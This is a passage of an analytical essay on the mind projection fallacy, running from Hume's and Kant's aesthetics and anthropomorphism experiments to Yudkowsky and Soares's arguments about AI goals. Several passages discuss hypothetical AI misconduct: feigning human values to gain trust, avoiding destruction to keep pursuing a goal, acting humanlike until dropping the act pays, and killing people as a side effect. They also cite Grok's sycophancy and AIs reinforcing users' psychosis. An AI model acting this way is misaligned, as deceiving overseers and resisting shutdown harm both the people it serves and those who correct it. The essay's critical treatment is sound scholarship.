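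As a third reader told them, they were partly arguing about a word. But the measuring device doesn't settle everything the other side cared about. It measures the light coming from a dress, which depends on the lamp as well as the cloth. A commenter in *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?* also says that two different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same to one person and different to another. A device could show that the mixtures differ, but you would still have to ask each person whether the colours match. Photographers and printers deal with this by agreeing on standard lighting and a standard viewer, which amounts to currying. Once those inputs are fixed, they can measure the colour of a dress and be wrong about it.

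### Kant and Hume

*Is Space the Form of External Intuition?* (2013) supports the complaint in *Seq Rerun Mind Projection Fallacy* that Kant did the reverse of what Yudkowsky accused him of. It explains that Kant's phrase "form of external intuition" refers to how we represent space in perception, not to the space in a physicist's theory. The space we represent in perception is three-dimensional and Euclidean, which means it follows the geometry most people learn at school.

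This clears Kant of mistaking part of his mind for part of the world as it is apart from us. But he also held that space is real for every outside object we can encounter. If that space has to be flat, nobody should ever measure a region where Euclid's geometry fails. General relativity predicts such regions. A *Scientific American* article quoted in *A Deuteronomy* explains that the theory gives the curvature of each small volume of space from the matter and energy inside it, and the theory's predictions have held up well.

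So Yudkowsky's charge is still partly right. Kant knew that he was describing the mind, but he expected the mind's geometry to limit what anyone could find in the world. A defender could say that Kant meant only space as it looks to us, which may well be flat. He would then be right, or at least not refuted, but his claim would imply nothing about the results of physics.

Yudkowsky's list of offenders also includes Hume, for his definition of a priori ideas. This is a little unfair, because Hume had described something much like the mind projection fallacy more than two centuries earlier. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, he describes taste as "gilding or staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment". He points out that Euclid explained every quality of the circle without mentioning its beauty. Hume's explanation is that beauty is an effect the circle has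 on a certain kind of mind, not something in the circle itself. He thinks the same of a pillar, which has only its dimensions and proportions until a suitable spectator sees it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume also thought that people who aren't thinking philosophically mistake the feeling of beauty for a property of the object because the feeling is calm. If he was right, sexual attraction is an odd example, since people tend to notice when they feel it.

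Hume's argument from the circle proves less than it seems to. A full list of the chemicals in chocolate wouldn't include "poisonous to dogs" either, yet chocolate is poisonous to dogs even when no dog is around. Hume agreed with an earlier philosopher, Francis Hutcheson, that calling an object beautiful is a claim about its tendency to cause a certain response. Philosophers call such a tendency a dispositional property. On this view, "attractive to humans" describes a real property of the woman, which she would still have if she were alone on the monster's planet. This property differs slightly from her score on Fred's function, because if human tastes changed, she might stop being attractive to humans but would still score 5 on Sexiness_20934.

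Some scholars doubt that beauty is just like heat or cold, because a critic who calls a work beautiful also endorses it, while someone who calls ice cold does not endorse the ice. This may help explain Fred's mistake. When he calls the woman attractive, he both describes her and expresses his desire, so he easily assumes that anyone who accepts the description will share the desire, though Bloogah could accept it without desiring her.

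### Mental pictures and a hidden sweet

Yudkowsky's claim about "Woman.sexiness" is also a claim about how brains work, which logic can't settle. The psychological evidence is stronger for the typical mind fallacy than for this claim. *Generalizing From One Example*, a LessWrong post, recounts a dispute from the late 1800s about whether people really see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. Francis Galton, an English scientist, gave people detailed questionnaires. About 5% had mental images as vivid as sight, about 3% had none, and the rest fell in between. Both those with images and those without had assumed that everyone else was like them, and those without had invented strained explanations for what other people told them. David Berman, a professor who taught the post's author, named this mistake the typical mind fallacy.

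You would expect this if people judge others by themselves. But it doesn't support "Woman.sexiness", because someone who pictures a tiger and assumes you can too hasn't mistaken the mental picture for a property of the tiger.

A well-known test for young children comes closer. As *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?* describes it, a puppet called Mary sees a sweet go under box A and then leaves. The experimenter moves the sweet to box B and asks the child where Mary will look for it. Very young children tend to choose box B, although Mary has no way of knowing that the sweet has moved. One reader tried a version on a three-year-old daughter, who gave the wrong answer with great confidence. (Another wondered whether some children take the puppet and the puppeteer for the same person, in which case box B would be correct.)

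A child who chooses box B may be thinking only about where the sweet is and ignoring what Mary knows, much as Fred ignores the admirer. Or the child may be thinking about Mary but assuming she knows what the child knows. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case the sweet really is under box B, so the child isn't mistaking a feeling for a fact about the world. A three-year-old's choice of box is also weak evidence about how adults judge attractiveness.

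The mistake about the monster may also have another explanation. *Generalizing From One Example* mentions some evidence that we predict how other people will react by imagining how we would, then adjusting for the ways they differ from us. A viewer who did this with the cover might imagine being the monster, feel attracted to the woman, and adjust too little. The viewer would then reach the same wrong answer without any record in the brain like "Woman.sexiness". Researchers could compare the two explanations by asking some viewers to imagine the scene from the monster's point of view before they say what it wants. This should help viewers who had not considered that point of view, but do little for those who had already imagined being the monster.

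## From the alien's desires to the goals of an AI

Yudkowsky first used the monster to make a point about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that people think they understand AI long before they do. He blamed this partly on anthropomorphism. People who know only that something is intelligent still think they can predict what it will do, because they imagine themselves in its place.

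People do the same with each other. Nobody can work out what a friend will do by tracing the friend's brain cells. Yudkowsky's *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008) says that people instead set up their own brains to imitate the friend's, with a shadow of the friend's anger and beliefs, and see what they feel like doing. This usually worked for our ancestors because they never had to predict a complex mind that wasn't human.

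Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason why it worked, drawing on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Suppose an adaptation needs ten independent genes, each carried by half the population. Only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would have all ten. The tenth gene would be useless to nearly everyone who carried it, since only 1 in 512 would have the other nine. Even if 90% of people had each gene, only about 35% would have the full set.

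Natural selection therefore can't build complex machinery out of ten scattered genes. It has to spread one useful gene until almost the whole species has it, then a second that depends on the first, and so on. As a result, the finished machinery is nearly universal in the species. Simpler differences can persist, so one robin may have smoother feathers than another even though both have wings.

Attraction to women is an awkward example because many humans don't feel it. The genetic argument covers the machinery of sexual desire but not whom a person desires. People who share the same machinery can also misread each other. One autistic reader of the 2008 post recalled that people took fidgeting for nervousness and a lack of visible reaction for not caring.

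An alien shares no ancestors with us, and an AI didn't evolve by natural selection, so the genetic argument gives no reason to expect either to have our emotions. As an example of wrongly attributing human emotions to an AI, Yudkowsky cites Agent Smith, a program in the film *The Matrix* whose face shows disgust at humanity just as a human face would.

### God, Superman and a computer called Uncomp

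Yudkowsky also cites an experiment to show that people anthropomorphize even when they know better. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, asked university students what God would be like if God existed. Nearly all agreed that God could do many mental tasks at once, and none thought God was in just one place at a time.

The students also heard eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy trapped by rocks in a river prays for help while God is answering another prayer in another part of the world. Before long, God pushes a rock aside. The students then had to say whether various statements had been in the story. One was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't say this, so the right answer was no. The same was true of all 22 statements that gave God human limits. Students were right about these 38.8%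 of the time, compared with 86.2% for plain facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone.

Another 15 students heard the stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a computer from the year 4093. Uncomp has sensors on every square centimetre of the Earth and no central processor. It never moves and can do many things at once. All but one of the students got full marks in a quiz on this description. They then correctly answered only 49.1% of the questions about Uncomp's limits, compared with 81.5% of those about plain facts. Some remembered Uncomp moving.

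Yudkowsky concludes that people who believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as human. But students scored about 50% for Uncomp, which is what someone would score by guessing every answer, so some may just have been confused about it. (The score for God was reliably below 50%.) The questions were about attention, movement and the senses, and didn't cover what Uncomp wanted. The questions could hardly have tested whether students wrongly gave Uncomp human feelings, because its description said it had separate programs for emotions and ethics.

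In a second study, students could take their time and keep the printed stories in front of them. The table shows their accuracy on the statements about the character's limits, as a percentage of their accuracy on plain facts.

| Character in the stories | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46% |
| God, with instructions to imagine God as radically different from a human | 56% |
| God | 62% |
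| God, after a survey about God's powers | 77% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek, invented beings with similar powers | 92% |

The errors nearly disappeared for Mog, Beebo and Swek, whose descriptions the students could consult at any time. Barrett and Keil took this as evidence that the students already thought of God as humanlike, and that the stories themselves don't make people anthropomorphize.

Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, attributes the result to the stories' wording. The river story says that "though" God was answering a distant prayer, God responded "before long". The word "though" suggests that being busy elsewhere might have delayed God, so a competent reader will naturally picture someone who does one thing at a time. Westh thinks the descriptions of Mog, Beebo and Swek outweighed such hints. He suggested rewriting the stories without the hints and repeating the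 test. Until somebody does, the experiment is fairly weak evidence of a habit that people bring to every nonhuman mind.

### The illustrator's second defence

Yudkowsky also imagines an argument with the illustrator, in which someone objects that a giant male bug would surely prefer giant female bugs. The illustrator answers that the alien may start out liking hard exoskeletons, but once it meets human women it will realise how much nicer soft skin is. The illustrator adds that if the alien's species has advanced enough technology, it will re-engineer itself to like soft skin.

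Perhaps the aliens could do this, but they would have to judge the change by the desires they already have, and by those desires soft skin is no improvement. Suppose somebody offered you a drug that would make you adore beetles and find people repulsive. You might refuse it even if you believed that it would work and that you would be happy afterwards. The illustrator concedes that the alien has different tastes, but still assumes that it would decide which tastes are worth having as a human would. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove".

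An AI could understand human values perfectly and still have no reason to adopt them, unless its existing goals gave it one. People can argue, as with the alien, that a very intelligent AI would come to understand human values, see that they were better, and change itself to share them, even if it started with strange goals. But this again assumes that the AI would judge what is "better" by human standards rather than its own.

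An agent might sometimes want to change its own desires. A smoker can want to stop wanting cigarettes because he also wants to live. An AI might similarly adopt a human value to gain people's trust, though pretending to have the value could work just as well. Someone who believes that moral truths motivate every sufficiently rational mind will also reject Yudkowsky's argument, since intelligence alone would then give the AI the desire it lacks. But this belief is much like Fred's assumption that anyone who sees an attractive woman clearly will want her, and it needs a separate argument.

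The argument also covers only changes that the AI chooses for itself. Developers can alter a model's goals by training it, whether or not the model would have chosen the change.

So the argument removes one reason to expect an AI to be friendly, but it doesn't show that the AI will be hostile. It counts just as much against expecting a vengeful AI, since resentment and revenge are human traits too. Yudkowsky was already making this point in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his proposal for building a benevolent AI, which has sections headed "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait" and "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity".

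He still held this view in 2025, when he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online supplement, considers the claim that AIs will turn on humanity because people made them work hard without pay. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this claim, even though it supports their side. They expect an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of pursuing something else, or as a step towards it. The monster example isn't enough to establish this prediction, which also depends on arguments about what goals training produces and what a capable AI would do to achieve them.

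### The monster in 2025

The same supplement returns to the magazine covers but explains them differently. In the 2008 post, the artist never thinks about the alien's mind, whereas in the 2025 account the artists imagine themselves in the alien's place, seeing the woman as attractive, and find nothing odd in the alien feeling the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would have seemed absurd to the artists for the alien to want to mate with a pine tree or a bag of pasta.

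In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky gave the first explanation but a little later also considered the second, that the artist got the idea by consulting his own brain. Yudkowsky and Soares say openly that they are guessing about the artists, and the commercial motives behind the covers are as much a problem for the new guess as for the old one.

If the new guess is right, asking people what an AI wants may only make them more confident that it wants what a human would want, because they will imagine being the AI. To answer correctly, they would need to know how the AI works.

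The supplement also describes an error opposite to anthropomorphism, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanomorphism. It means expecting an AI to behave like a stereotyped "mere machine". One example is imagining that an AI would blindly carry on with a task until it wiped out humanity, never knowing that people wanted something else. An AI that was good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it might not care.

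Their main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" In 1996, IBM's Deep Blue stunned him by giving up a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch in 1997. He had expected the computer to play like a person without intuition, making logical moves but missing creative ones. Deep Blue searched for winning moves, and some of those looked creative to a human.

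Like the attractiveness of the woman on the cover, a chess move's creativity depends on the observer. A move can win regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but it looks creative only to a player with certain expectations. Kasparov treated creativity as a property of the move itself, one that a machine without imagination couldn't produce. Yudkowsky and Soares think both errors come from the belief that a mind must work like a human one to work at all. That belief leads some people to conclude that a working AI must be humanlike, and others to conclude that an AI that isn't humanlike can't work.

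### A warning that doesn't say where to look

A commenter on *Humans in Funny Suits* objected that telling people to "beware of assuming aliens are like you" is "very weak advice". A warning about your judgement when drunk is more useful because you can use it to decide when to doubt yourself and when not to, while a general warning can only make you less certain about everything.

Barrett and Keil's second study supports the commenter. Telling students to think of God as radically different from a human did not significantly change their answers. Students did much better when they were given a description of what Mog, Beebo and Swek could do.

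Yudkowsky's account suggests that it is risky to expect jealousy, humour or a sense of fairness in an AI merely because it is intelligent, since these depend on complicated machinery that evolved in humans. It is safer to predict behaviour that would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Fear makes people run from danger, but the chess computer Deep Blue defended its king without being afraid. An AI without fear might likewise avoid destruction, because it couldn't achieve its goal afterwards.

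Even this rule doesn't exclude coincidences. Another commenter pointed out that if an alien's brain were as sloppily put together as ours, its sexual desires might misfire and fix on humans. That could happen, but nobody would have reason to expect it before seeing the alien.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Yudkowsky's broadest argument against anthropomorphism uses a map of mind design space, the range of all possible minds. One tiny circle contains all humans, and a slightly larger one contains all biological life. The rest of the map is for other possible minds, and two AIs might differ from each other more than you differ from a petunia.

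But you can infer little from the number of strange possible minds about how likely developers are to build one. There are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings, and hardly any of them spell an English word, but you expect to find words when you open a novel because you know how novels are written. Treating an AI as a random draw from all possible minds would mean mistaking your own ignorance for a fact about how developers make it, which is the error Jaynes complained of.

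Yudkowsky's main point, that knowing an AI is intelligent isn't enough to tell you it wants what you want, holds even if minds aren't picked at random from the map. The chapter says that much of the missing knowledge comes from design. No general method can tell you whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers make chips that do because they choose designs they understand. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would instead accumulate algorithms without knowing why they worked, and would trust the result to be friendly.

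In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that training will produce only a narrow range of minds. According to a summary of his objections, he compares this to real-world data, which usually fills only a small part of the space it could occupy. The comparison suggests that trained AIs will resemble one another, but it doesn't show that they will resemble us, since that narrow range could be far from human minds. To argue that they will, Pope also claims that machine-learning systems use processes quite similar to those in humans and learn mostly from human writing.

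### Learning from human writing

In 2006 Yudkowsky could treat an AI as a mind that inherited nothing from humans. A language model does inherit something, because it learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge amount of human writing. A commenter on the 2008 post had already asked how alien an intelligence could be if it "grew up" in human culture, under pressure to work well with people. This objection is stronger than the one about the size of the map, because it gives a specific reason for an AI to be like us.

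In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a model learns a great deal about words such as "love" and "kindness", because predicting text requires knowing how people use them. But they deny that it will therefore pursue love and kindness as we understand them. They think its behaviour comes from a tangle of machinery, and they point to AIs that seem to make an effort to keep psychotic people psychotic.

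Yudkowsky has made a similar point by comparing a model to a good actor, who can play you convincingly without sharing your aims or limits. To predict what you will write next, a model has to represent some of how you think, but it may do so with mechanisms quite unlike yours. On this view, the model's humanlike speech is evidence about the part it is playing.

But this reply shows only that a model could write like a person without having a person's motives. Developing something like kindness might be a simple way to predict what kind people write, and the comparison doesn't rule that out. Ordinary conversation is weak evidence about whether a model is humanlike or only acting, because it would talk like a person in either case. It would be more useful to watch what a model does in situations that human writers rarely describe, especially when it could gain something by no longer acting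 like a person.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of the supplement, cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of strange behaviour. Musk wanted it to seek the truth, but admitted that it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". It sometimes answered as if it were Musk, against the company's wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "bizarre and sycophantic alien entity". Grok's behaviour is not what Musk asked for, but plenty of people flatter and are easily manipulated, so its eagerness to please is poor evidence that its motives are alien.

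If models do take on human motives from their training text, that is only partly reassuring, because people write about revenge, envy and ambition as well as kindness, and have written many stories in which machines rebel against their makers. Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed the vengeful AI because nobody may assume humanlike emotions "without further argument". Training on human writing might provide that argument, which would make both resentment and kindness in an AI more plausible.
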